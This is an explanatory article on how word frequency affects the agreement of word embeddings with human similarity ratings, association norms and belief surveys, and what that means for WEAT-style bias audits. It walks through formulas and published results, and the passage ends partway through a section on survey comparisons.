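# Do word embeddings match human beliefs better for frequent words, and what does that mean for bias audits?

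## What an embedding bias test measures

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Embeddings are used in applications such as web search, but they also carry the stereotypes of the people who wrote the text. If the vector for *nurse* is closer to the vector for *she* than to the vector for *he*, the writers presumably associated nursing with women. An embedding bias test measures that association, but the result also depends on how often each word occurs in the text.

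### How a program learns a vector

Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The simplest way to use this idea is to count how often words occur near each other. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from Wikipedia, where *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times, while *computer* occurs near *cherry* twice and near *digital* 1,670 times. Each word's counts form a vector, though a very long one that consists mostly of zeros.

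Modern methods learn a much shorter vector, often of about 300 numbers. Skip-gram, the best-known method in the word2vec software, starts by giving every word a random vector and then works through the text. At the word *apricot* in "a tablespoon of apricot jam", the program moves the vector for *apricot* a little towards the vectors of *jam* and the other neighbours, and a little away from the vectors of a few words drawn at random, such as *aardvark*. The size of each move depends on how likely the program currently rates the pairing of a word w with a neighbour c:

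P(c is a neighbour of w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

Here c·w is the dot product, the sum of the two vectors' entries multiplied pair by pair. The vectors move a lot if a true neighbour has a probability near 0, but hardly at all if its probability is already near 1.

Research on bias also often uses GloVe and FastText. GloVe learns vectors from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities across the whole corpus (the text collection). FastText learns vectors for fragments of words, such as *whe* and *her* in *where*, and adds them up, so it can build a vector even for a word missing from its training text. All three methods produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word, so *mouse* has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. BERT and later language models produce contextual embeddings, with a separate vector for each occurrence of a word.

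In skip-gram, each occurrence of a word leads to another round of small updates to its vector, so frequent words get many more updates than rare ones. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the 2021 English Wikipedia, *he* occurs about 11.7 million times, *she* about 3.5 million, *European* about 380,000 and *African* about 234,000. The rarest words in the paper's analysis occur around a hundred times, so the vector for *he* is trained on roughly a hundred thousand times as many occurrences as theirs.

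### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how related two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors x and y with n numbers each:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (√(x₁² + … + xₙ²) × √(y₁² + … + yₙ²))

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jurafsky and Martin represent each word by how often it appears near *pie*, *data* and *computer*, and get a cosine of 0.996 between *digital* and *information* but only 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*.

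Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths to correct for word frequency. A common word has more neighbours and higher counts, so its vector is longer and its raw dot product with almost any other word would be high. Dividing removes the effect of length, but frequency can also affect a vector's direction. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) notes that words of similar frequency are closer than their meanings warrant, even when measured by cosine similarity.

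### What people's answers can be compared with

A cosine of 0.3 means little by itself. Researchers compare cosines with human data to find out whether they reflect how people think. These data come in several forms, which may not agree with one another.

Similarity ratings are the most common kind of human data. People judge how alike two words are, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In SimLex-999, *vanish* and *disappear* get 9.8, *muscle* and *bone* 3.65, and *hole* and *agreement* 0.3. SimLex-999 measures strict likeness (*cup* and *mug*) rather than relatedness (*cup* and *coffee*), while the older WordSim-353 is less strict. Free-association norms measure relatedness directly. People see a word and name the first word that comes to mind, and the share who give a particular answer measures the strength of the link. Someone who thinks of coffee on seeing *cup* doesn't believe that a cup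 resembles coffee, so an embedding can match one kind of data and miss the other without any fault in its training.

Survey scales measure beliefs more directly. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as happy and sad or hard and soft. The Glasgow Norms, a more recent set of ratings, include a gender score for about 5,500 words. Valentini and colleagues class words rated 2 or less as male and words rated 6 or more as female. Ratings like these can show whether an embedding reflects people's beliefs when it places *battle* closer than *beauty* to men.

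The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, measures associations by how fast people sort words instead of by their stated opinions. Participants sort the words with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words; in another, the pairing is reversed. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and researchers take the difference in reaction time as the strength of the association. Psychologists still use the test widely, but Watters, Cummins and Roche (2023), in *How to Build and How not to Build an Implicit Measure*, object to its conceptual ambiguity and to artefacts of its procedure. An embedding that reproduces IAT results has matched a contested measure of attitudes, which is some evidence that it reflects what people believe, but not conclusive evidence.

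### The Word Embedding Association Test

The standard embedding bias test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), copies the design of the IAT but uses cosines instead of reaction times. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) proposed it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The test scores two sets of target words, X and Y (say, European American and African American first names), against two sets of reference words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Many papers call the reference words attribute words.

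The score of a single target word w is the difference between two averages:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over the words a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over the words b in B

For example, if a name has cosines of 0.30 and 0.26 with two pleasant words, and 0.18 and 0.14 with two unpleasant words, the averages are 0.28 and 0.16. The name's score is the difference, 0.12. A positive score means the name is closer to the pleasant words. With *she* as the only word in A and *he* as the only word in B, the same formula gives the gender score that Valentini and colleagues use.

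The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts one total from the other:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size d puts the difference on a common scale. It divides the gap between the two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the scores of all the target words together:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

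Suppose the name above has a companion in X that scores 0.08, and the two names in Y score 0.02 and −0.02. The test statistic is 0.20 − 0.00 = 0.20. The average scores are 0.10 and 0, the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.054, and d is about 1.86. (With so few words it matters whether the software divides by four or by three when it computes the spread. Dividing by three gives 1.61.)

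It is a bit misleading to judge WEAT's d, as readers often do, by the thresholds psychologists use for Cohen's d, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The usual Cohen's d divides by the spread within each group and has no upper limit. WEAT divides by the spread across both sets together, which grows with the gap between them. With sets of equal size, its d can therefore never exceed 2, so a result of 1.8 is close to the maximum.

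The permutation test then checks whether the grouping of the target words matters. It pools X and Y, splits the pool into two equal sets in every possible way, and finds the share of splits that give a larger statistic than the real one:

p = share of splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

Four names can be split into two sets of two in only six ways. The real split gives the largest statistic of the six, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17, if we count the real split among them. That is the lowest p-value possible with four names. Eight names per set allow 12,870 splits. Anyone who writes the test from scratch should follow the paper's formula, which reshuffles the target words, rather than its prose, which describes permuting the attribute words.

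The effect size d and the p-value have different meanings in the WEAT and the IAT because, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. The p-value therefore doesn't measure how much the writers of the text differ from one another. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) also objects to the comparison between the two tests, because text contains both deliberate opinions and unintended associations, and the WEAT doesn't separate them.

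### The results of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests with word lists from published psychology studies. They used GloVe vectors that others had trained on 840 billion words of web text, then repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

| Target words | Reference words | d in the IAT | d, GloVe | d, word2vec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
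| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names, from an IAT | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| European American / African American names, from a hiring experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The hiring-experiment names again | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
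| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

With GloVe, all ten results were in the expected direction and statistically significant. In a related calculation, the gender scores of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. These results were a striking success for a method that uses only information about which words occur near each other, and they made WEAT the standard test.

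The last column is more relevant to word frequency. The results for flowers, instruments, mathematics and science barely changed, and neither did those for male and female names, which are very common ones such as *John* and *Lisa*. The large drops all came in tests that compare names by race or by age, and the effect for old people's names (*Mortimer*, *Gertrude*) vanished. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the smaller corpus, in which less common terms, especially names, occur so seldom that their statistics are "noisier". This is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the two embeddings also differ in method and in the kind of text.

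The IAT list had 50 names per group, but 18 of the African American names were too rare in the web text to have a GloVe vector. Caliskan and colleagues left them out and deleted 18 European American names at random, which left 32 in each set. They cut the hiring-experiment list from 18 names per group to 16 in the same way. In an earlier draft of the paper, they explain that they wanted the largest available corpus partly to get vectors for relatively uncommon names. They matched the two sets in size but did not match the remaining names by frequency.

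### Two uses of the same test

A bias audit of this kind can have a text collection as its object, or a model.

In the first case, the auditor uses the embedding as an instrument to find out what beliefs the writers expressed. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) took separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century and measured the straight-line distance, rather than the cosine, from occupation words to words for women and to words for men. On average the occupations lay nearer to men, but the gap narrowed from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those jobs rose. Garg and colleagues also compared their scores with surveys in which people had rated 300 adjectives as typical of men or of women, but they had to drop 70 of the adjectives because they were too infrequent in the historical text.

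In the second case, an organisation wants to use the vectors in a product and needs to know whether they will make it treat groups of people differently. Caliskan and colleagues describe a simple program that scores film reviews by adding up how close each word is to positive and negative words. With the vectors they tested, a review would score higher for mentioning an actor with a European American name than one with an African American name.

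Researchers currently use embedding bias tests to study both society and models. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists applications of such tests to clinical notes, legal opinions and court proceedings, and adaptations of WEAT to language, image and speech models. Both uses rely on the same formulas, so it is easy to mistake a result about a model for a finding about society.

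### Noise and frequency shift

Word frequency can distort a score in two ways. The first is noise. A rare name's vector depends on a handful of sentences, so its score varies with the sample of text. If the name that scored 0.12 is rare, and 0.12 is also the score that unlimited text would give, one sample might give 0.03 and another 0.20. The scores scatter around the right value without favouring either side, which weakens their agreement with human ratings. Averaging over many names reduces the noise.

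If every sample gives about 0.17 because the name's frequency, not its meaning, brings its vector nearer to the pleasant words, the error is called frequency shift. Retraining won't expose it because the same error recurs each time, and adding more names of similar frequency won't average it out.

Noise and shift also affect a WEAT result differently. Noise increases the spread of the scores, which is the denominator of d, and so tends to pull d towards zero. An audit of rare names may then miss a real stereotype. Shift can also hide a stereotype, but it can create a false one or reverse a real one too. The permutation test does not protect against this. If one set of names is rarer than the other, reshuffling the names breaks up the difference in frequency along with the difference in group, so an auditor can't tell from a small p-value which of the two mattered.

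Some frequency effects cancel out. If common names had cosines 0.05 higher with every word, the example name would have 0.35 and 0.31 with the pleasant words and 0.23 and 0.19 with the unpleasant ones, and its score would still be 0.12. If pleasant words had higher cosines with every name, all the scores would rise, but the difference between the two sets of names would not change. Effects that depend on the target word and the reference word together do not cancel out. With GloVe, for example, Valentini and colleagues found that frequent target words tend to be closer to the more frequent of two reference words, and infrequent ones to the less frequent. The direction of the distortion also varies between kinds of model. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) report in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that in BERT, the cosine understates the similarity of frequent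 words relative to human judgements.

*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* reports that anti-Black WEAT scores computed from American social media text correlate strongly with several measures of racial hostility across metropolitan areas, even after controls for social and demographic differences. But the frequency of Black names relative to White names in each area's text accounted for all of these correlations, because the embeddings tended to group rare words with negative ones. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence that the test works than they first appear.

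Whether such a shift counts as an error depends on what the test is for. It is an error if the test is meant to show what the writers believed, since they may have expressed nothing unpleasant about people with rare names. In an audit of the film-review program, the lower score is real whatever its cause, and a review that mentions an actor with a rare name will get it. But the auditor would be wrong to blame the writers' prejudice, and might then look for less prejudiced text in which the names would be just as rare.

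## Checking scores against human similarity judgements

To judge how far to trust an embedding, an auditor can compare its cosines with human similarity ratings, separately for common and rare words. Static embeddings such as word2vec agree with people much less on very rare words, but frequency makes little difference among fairly common words. BERT's cosines are systematically too low for frequent words.

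### How to compare frequency bands

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the word pairs instead of the scores themselves. The auditor ranks the pairs once by human rating and once by cosine, takes the difference d between each pair's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs. Suppose people rank four pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the embedding swaps the top two. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. (The formula assumes that no pairs tie.) Many papers multiply the result by 100.

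To find the effect of frequency, the auditor counts how often each word occurs in the embedding's training text, divides the words into bands, and computes ρ within each band. A pair belongs to a band only if both its words do. Pairs that combine a rare and a common word need a separate class, which matters because many bias audits compare rare names with common adjectives. If the training text isn't available, the auditor has to use a similar one. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, estimated BERT's word counts from a 2020 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of books.

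A frequency band can score low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the vectors. It may contain too few word pairs for a precise estimate. The 95% margin of error around a low correlation is about ±0.10 with 350 pairs, but ±0.25 with 61. People may also disagree more about rare words, and an embedding can't match unreliable ratings. And if nearly all the pairs in a band are unrelated in meaning, their ratings differ little, which leaves little ranking for the embedding to match.

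Correlation within a band also misses some shifts in cosine caused by frequency. If every cosine in the rare band were 0.1 too high, the order of the pairs would stay the same, and so would ρ. To detect such a shift, the auditor has to check whether cosines still differ with frequency among pairs that people rate as equally similar.

### Seven static models on a billion words

The most direct test by frequency band is Sahlgren and Lenci's *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models* (2016). They trained seven models on the first billion words of ukWaC, a collection of web text.

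Four of the models start from a table of how often words occur near each other. The simplest uses the raw counts. PPMI replaces each count with pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts, and discards negative values. The other two compress the PPMI table by singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Truncated SVD keeps the top 200 directions, while inverted SVD drops those and keeps the next 2,800. A fifth model, Random Indexing, gives every word a random vector and adds up the vectors of its neighbours. The last two, both from word2vec, are skip-gram and CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours.

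Sahlgren and Lenci used five benchmarks. TOEFL and ESL are multiple-choice synonym tests. SimLex-999, MEN and the Stanford Rare Words set contain human ratings of word pairs. They pooled all the test words, sorted them by frequency in the billion-word text, and divided the list into three equal parts. The high band runs from *do* (3,515,086 occurrences) to *organism* (16,830), the medium band from *desirable* (16,795) to *prickly* (729), and the low band from *boardwalk* (728) to words that occur once. This gave 1,387 test items in the high band, 656 in the medium band and 350 in the low band. The other 3,458 items combined words from different bands.

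| Model | High | Medium | Low | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw counts | 32.6 | 35.8 | 12.6 | 27.1 |
| PPMI | 55.5 | 57.8 | 25.8 | 47.7 |
| Truncated SVD | 50.5 | 54.8 | 17.9 | 41.1 |
| Inverted SVD | 63.3 | 69.3 | 10.9 | 57.2 |
| Random Indexing | 53.1 | 48.0 | 23.3 | 46.4 |
| Skip-gram | 68.8 | 62.0 | 18.8 | 56.9 |
| CBOW | 62.7 | 59.5 | 27.1 | 52.2 |

Every model does far worse in the low band. Skip-gram falls from 62.0 to 18.8, and even CBOW, the best model for rare words, reaches only 27.1. Between the high and medium bands the differences are small and go both ways. The word2vec models and Random Indexing do better on the most frequent words, but all four models that start from a count table do slightly better on the medium band. (The paper's conclusion lists inverted SVD among the models that do best on frequent words, but its own figures show the opposite.)

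Each score in the table averages the percentage of correct answers on the synonym tests with rank correlations, multiplied by 100, on the other three tests, so it is not itself a correlation. Sahlgren and Lenci admit that the two measures aren't directly comparable and average them only to give an idea of overall performance. For example, guessing on TOEFL earns 25%, while random ratings give a correlation of about 0. Skip-gram's score of 68.8 in the high band combines single-test scores that range from 36.4 to 87.5.

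The averages are even less reliable in the low band. All seven models have a lowest single-test score of exactly zero, which suggests that one of the five tests contained almost no pairs of rare words. Some of the highest scores there (78.5, 42.8 and 35.7) are what 11, 6 and 5 correct answers on a test of only 14 questions would give. If one test counted as zero only because it was nearly empty, skip-gram's average over the other four would be about 23 instead of 18.8. That is still far below 62, so the drop is real, but its exact size is unreliable.

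The bands also contain different words from different tests, and rare words may be harder to judge for reasons other than their rarity. Another experiment by Sahlgren and Lenci avoids this problem. They trained the same models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, so the test words and human ratings stayed the same while each word's count rose roughly tenfold each time. On SimLex-999, which contains mostly common words, skip-gram scored 3.6, 28.3, 40.8 and 41.9. On Rare Words it scored 1.5, 2.4, 11.7 and 24.5. The last increase in training text added only 1.1 points on SimLex-999 but doubled the score on Rare Words. The pattern isn't perfectly consistent, because the same increase raised the score on MEN, another set of mostly common words, from 52.8 to 67.0. Still, the results suggest that a word needs a certain number of occurrences before its vector becomes reliable,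 and that further occurrences help less and less.

The mixed class is perhaps the most relevant to bias audits, and its scores are fairly reassuring. Skip-gram scores 56.9 on it, much closer to its medium score than to its low one. However, the class pairs common words with both moderately common and very rare ones, so an audit of very rare names can't count on a score that high.

### The Rare Words benchmark

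Luong, Socher and Manning (2013) introduced the Stanford Rare Words set of 2,034 word pairs in *Better Word Representations with Recursive Neural Networks for Morphology*. They wanted to improve the vectors of rare words by using word parts such as stems and endings, but the scores were still low. Stanford's natural language processing group lists correlations of 0.23 and 0.32 on Rare Words for the project's two sets of vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 on WordSim-353 and two older sets of noun pairs.

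The human ratings are part of the problem. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations*, decided against using the Rare Words benchmark because its raters agreed too little and its annotations were inconsistent. Yang and Yin (2022), in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*, put the upper bound for agreement on Rare Words at about 0.43, compared with 0.90 for CARD-660, a newer benchmark of rare words. A model can exceed this bound because an average over several raters is more stable than any one rater's opinion. Yang and Yin measured a correlation of 0.58 for skip-gram on 349 of the Rare Words pairs.

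That 0.58 is also far above the 0.245 that Sahlgren and Lenci found. Their skip-gram vectors were trained on one billion words, while Yang and Yin used vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news. Yang and Yin also kept only the pairs that all their methods could score, which probably removed many of the rarest words.

On CARD-660, where the ratings are better, the embeddings in Yang and Yin's comparison had an average correlation of only 0.01. Just 52 pairs remained in this test, so the true figure could easily be 0.2, but it is unlikely to be near the values normal for common words. Unreliable raters can't explain this result, so it is better evidence against static embeddings of rare words than the low scores on Stanford's set.

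### Does more frequency help among common words?

Yang and Yin mainly wanted to compare embeddings with measures that count the steps between two words in WordNet, a hand-built network of word meanings. They also broke down their results by word frequency in the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words. The noun pairs come from SimLex-999 and the verb pairs from SimVerb-3500, a similar set of ratings.

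| Model | Nouns: under 3,000 | Nouns: 3,000–10,000 | Nouns: over 10,000 | Verbs: under 1,000 | Verbs: 1,000–5,000 | Verbs: over 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip-gram | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| GloVe | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| PARAGRAM+CF | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
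| BERT | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Yang and Yin conclude that embeddings may do better for more frequent words, but their noun results for plain static embeddings don't support this. Skip-gram, GloVe and FastText match human judgements less well in the highest frequency band than in the lowest. These differences may be due to chance, since the three bands contain only 61, 104 and 70 noun pairs, and Yang and Yin found no significant variation for nouns in their own tests. The verb bands are larger, and they show a weak upward trend for skip-gram and GloVe but not for FastText. Only PARAGRAM+CF improves clearly with frequency for both nouns and verbs. Its makers adjusted the vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms, so the improvement may only reflect better coverage of common words in those lists.

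The apparent conflict with Sahlgren and Lenci's results arises because "rare" means different things in the two studies. A noun with 3,000 occurrences in the British National Corpus occurs about 30 times per million words. Sahlgren and Lenci's high band starts at about 17 per million, so Yang and Yin's upper two noun bands lie entirely inside it. Sahlgren and Lenci's low band, where agreement fell sharply, is below 0.73 per million, and SimLex-999 has very few words that rare. Together, the results show that agreement rises steeply with frequency among rare words and then levels off.

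Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, which a static embedding has to blend into one vector. In Yang and Yin's verb pairs, skip-gram's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.54 for verbs with fewer than three senses to 0.15 for those with more than eight. The extra meanings may cancel some of the benefit of appearing more often, so an auditor who compares frequency bands should also check the number of senses.

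### Free-association norms

Bias tests measure association rather than similarity, so it would be useful to know whether embeddings match human free associations less well for rare words. No study seems to have broken down agreement with free-association norms by word frequency, and the existing comparisons give only indirect evidence.

Word associations have a direction, so scoring an embedding against these norms takes some care. *Evaluation by Association* (Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen, 2017) gives an example from the University of South Florida norms, where 27% of people who saw *lunch* wrote *dinner*, but fewer than 10% of those who saw *dinner* wrote *lunch*. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't match both figures. Vulić and colleagues therefore rank the responses to each cue word separately and average the correlations over cues. They also use measures from search-engine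 research, which give a model a higher score for ranking the real responses above the rest of the vocabulary.

*Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) reports correlations of only 0.16 to 0.25 between the cosines of word2vec and GloVe vectors and the strength of association in the Florida norms. Raw counts of how often the two words occurred together did about as well. Most of the words were fairly frequent, and Nematzadeh and colleagues left the question of rare words to future work. Increasing the training text from 8 million to 100 billion words raised the correlation for word2vec's CBOW model only from 0.22 to 0.25. But when they ranked 3,951 possible responses by a probability computed from the vectors, the median rank of the most common human response improved from 48th to 13th. More occurrences per word probably contributed to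 this improvement, though the larger corpus was also of a different kind.

In *FAST*, Evert and Lapesa (2021) tried to keep frequency out of the comparison. They built a multiple-choice test with 12,329 items from two large collections of norms. Given *giraffe*, for example, a model has to choose between *neck*, *apple* and *wine*. Where they could, they picked wrong answers about as common as the right one, because similarity scores "often show frequency bias". Otherwise, a model could choose the right answer merely because it is a common word.

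Song, Feng and colleagues (2025, *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*) used this test on static embeddings, on contextual embeddings from BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and on recent chat models such as GPT-4.1, which had to name the associated word. The static embeddings and the chat models often got 80% or more right, and the contextual embeddings did significantly worse. Song and colleagues first removed 898 items containing words that were missing from word2vec, GloVe or FastText. The missing words were presumably among the rarest, so the scores may be higher than they would be on the full test.

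### BERT understates the similarity of frequent words

Zhou and colleagues found a problem with frequent words in contextual embeddings. They used two data sets in which people judged words in sentences. Word-in-Context (WiC) has 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word, and experts' dictionary senses determine whether the word means the same in both. For example, *carry* has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The Stanford Contextualized Word Similarity set (SCWS) has ordinary people's similarity ratings, from 1 to 10, for pairs of different words and for the same word in two sentences.

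For WiC, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the shared word and fitted a regression:

cosine = a + b × log₂(frequency) + other factors

The coefficient b is the change in cosine when a word's frequency doubles. Zhou and colleagues ran the regression separately for pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings, so differences in meaning, at least as the experts classed them, couldn't produce the result. Without other factors, b was −0.011 for the same meaning and −0.014 for different meanings. After they allowed for the number of senses, whether the word had the same form in both sentences, and whether it was a noun or a verb, b was still −0.010 and −0.013. For the same relation in meaning, a word a thousand times as frequent as another (about ten doublings) thus has a cosine about 0.10 to 0.13 lower.

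SCWS allowed a finer check because the regression could include the human rating itself. For pairs of different words, doubling the frequency lowered the cosine by 0.008, while each extra point of human-rated similarity raised it by 0.02. Ten doublings of frequency therefore lower the cosine as much as a four-point drop on the ten-point rating scale.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cosine predicts human judgements less reliably for common words. They classified WiC pairs as having the same meaning if their cosine was above 0.8, and this rule was right for 66% of pairs. In the most frequent tenth of the examples, experts labelled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% had cosines above 0.8.

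This problem is different from the low scores of static embeddings on rare words. A cut-off of 0.8 for all words fails on frequent ones because their cosines are all somewhat lower, and a lower cut-off for those words might fix many of the errors. Zhou and colleagues don't report a separate correlation for each frequency band, so BERT may well rank pairs of frequent words as accurately as pairs of rare ones. Their attempt to predict the SCWS ratings also supports this possibility. Adding frequency to a model that already used the cosine, the number of senses and whether the two words were the same raised the explained share of the variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%. They conclude that a simple linear correction won't solve the problem. The small increase also means that the shift has little effect on overall agreement, though it can matter a lot when an auditor compares words of very different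 frequency. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) proposes correcting the shift by discounting the length of frequent words' vectors.

### Words that a model splits into pieces

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 items and splits other words into pieces, such as *tomfoolery* into *tom*, *fo*, *ole* and *ry*. Most such words are rare, so Garí Soler and colleagues could study splitting and frequency together, using BERT and three similar models (CharacterBERT, ELECTRA and XLNet). They averaged each word's vectors from ten sentences and compared the cosines between these averages with a similarity score computed from WordNet. That score is a rough substitute for human ratings, since its correlation with those in SimLex-999 is 0.55 for nouns and 0.39 for verbs.

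To test the effect of frequency, Garí Soler and colleagues divided the pairs into a low- and a high-frequency half, separately for different kinds of words and for pairs with zero, one or two split words. This gave 36 comparisons across the four models. Scores agreed better with WordNet for the low-frequency pairs in 22 comparisons and for the high-frequency pairs in 11, with three ties. Many of the differences are only a few hundredths, so they don't prove that rare words do better, but the results show no sign of the sharp drop for rare words that Sahlgren and Lenci found.

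Many of these words were very rare. Among nouns with a single sense, the split ones in the two-split pairs typically occurred about 35 times per billion words, which would put them well within Sahlgren and Lenci's low band. BERT's correlation with WordNet was 0.49 for pairs of unsplit single-sense nouns and 0.43 for pairs of split ones. Part of the reason is that the ten sentences help the model infer what a rare word means. When Garí Soler and colleagues gave the models single words without sentences, the high-frequency pairs did better in 22 of the 36 comparisons. An auditor who gives a contextual model names without sentences loses the help that context provides.

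The study also supports Zhou and colleagues' finding of a shift. Pairs of two split words had clearly higher cosines than other pairs, although Garí Soler and colleagues had balanced the WordNet scores so that all groups were equally similar in meaning. On WiC, they used unsplit words to set the cosine cut-off between same and different meanings. When they applied it to the 97 pairs in which a split word had two different meanings, BERT's cosines were too high in all but 18. This shift is in the opposite direction to that of very frequent words, whose cosines are too low.

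Agreement also depends on how much the two words in a pair differ in frequency. Garí Soler and colleagues found that scores matched human judgements better in almost every comparison when the words differed in frequency by a factor of less than about 1.8. This is a problem for a bias test that compares rare names with common adjectives, even when the names have good vectors.

### Newer models

It is unclear whether either pattern persists in the text-embedding models developers use in late 2026. There seem to be no published tests of these models by word-frequency band, and recent work on language models covers only parts of the question.

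*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares word similarities in models with similarities derived from a task in which people pick the odd word out. The static embeddings, FastText and word2vec, matched the human similarities best, with correlations above 0.5, while BERT and GPT-2 did worse. In all the models except GPT-2, similarities were also weakly related to word frequency. This effect was strongest in BERT, which fits the shift that Zhou and colleagues found.

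Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested 32 generative language models on sets of three words. Even small models can match human similarity judgements as well as people match one another, if researchers use the models' internal vectors rather than their answers. The best layer to take the vectors from varied widely between models. Linhardt and colleagues focused mainly on model size, layers and training to follow instructions, and less on word frequency.

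In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT models rated how strongly people experience what each word refers to through each of the senses. The correlation between word frequency and the distances computed from these ratings was negligible, at about −0.07. But the ratings are answers to questions, and a model can answer well about rare words even if the cosines between its vectors are distorted.

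An auditor using a current embedding model therefore has to test it directly. The correlation with human judgements within each frequency band shows whether rare words have noisier scores, and a regression like Zhou and colleagues' shows whether frequency shifts the cosines.

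## Checking scores against surveys of beliefs about people

The conclusions of a bias audit are about beliefs, for example that people think of nurses as women, so agreement with similarity ratings isn't enough to show that the audit works. Surveys of beliefs are a more relevant check, but they provide only weak evidence about the effect of word frequency. In the most direct test, frequency did not consistently predict which beliefs an embedding reproduced. However, that study's own word list consisted of common words, and the test could easily have missed a steep drop in agreement among rare ones. Agreement depends more clearly on how extreme a belief is and on how much people's beliefs vary across the words on the list.

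### Seventeen kinds of belief

In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed 247 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, about 57 identities. An identity is a word for a kind of person, such as *nurse*, *toddler*, *senator* or *thug*. Each respondent rated four identities, and about 15 people rated each one.

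The questions covered 17 dimensions. Three follow Osgood's tradition: evaluation (bad or good), potency (powerless or powerful) and activity (quiet or noisy). Two more are age and gender. For another five, respondents guessed what percentage of people with a given identity, such as thugs, are White, Hispanic, Asian, Middle Eastern or Black. On average, they guessed that 42.4% of thugs were Black, a higher figure than for any other identity except *criminal*. The last seven measure how strongly an identity brings to mind an institution such as family, medicine or politics.

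Joseph and Morgan compared these answers with twelve public embeddings, including word2vec and all the public GloVe and FastText vectors. They left out *police officer* because some embeddings have no vectors for two-word phrases. They tried several lists of reference words and seven formulas for a word's position between the two ends of a scale. One of the formulas is the same as the WEAT's score for a single word. They repeated the analysis with three older surveys, which covered the gender of 287 occupations, the personality of 195 nationalities and occupations, and the evaluation, potency and activity of 654 identities.

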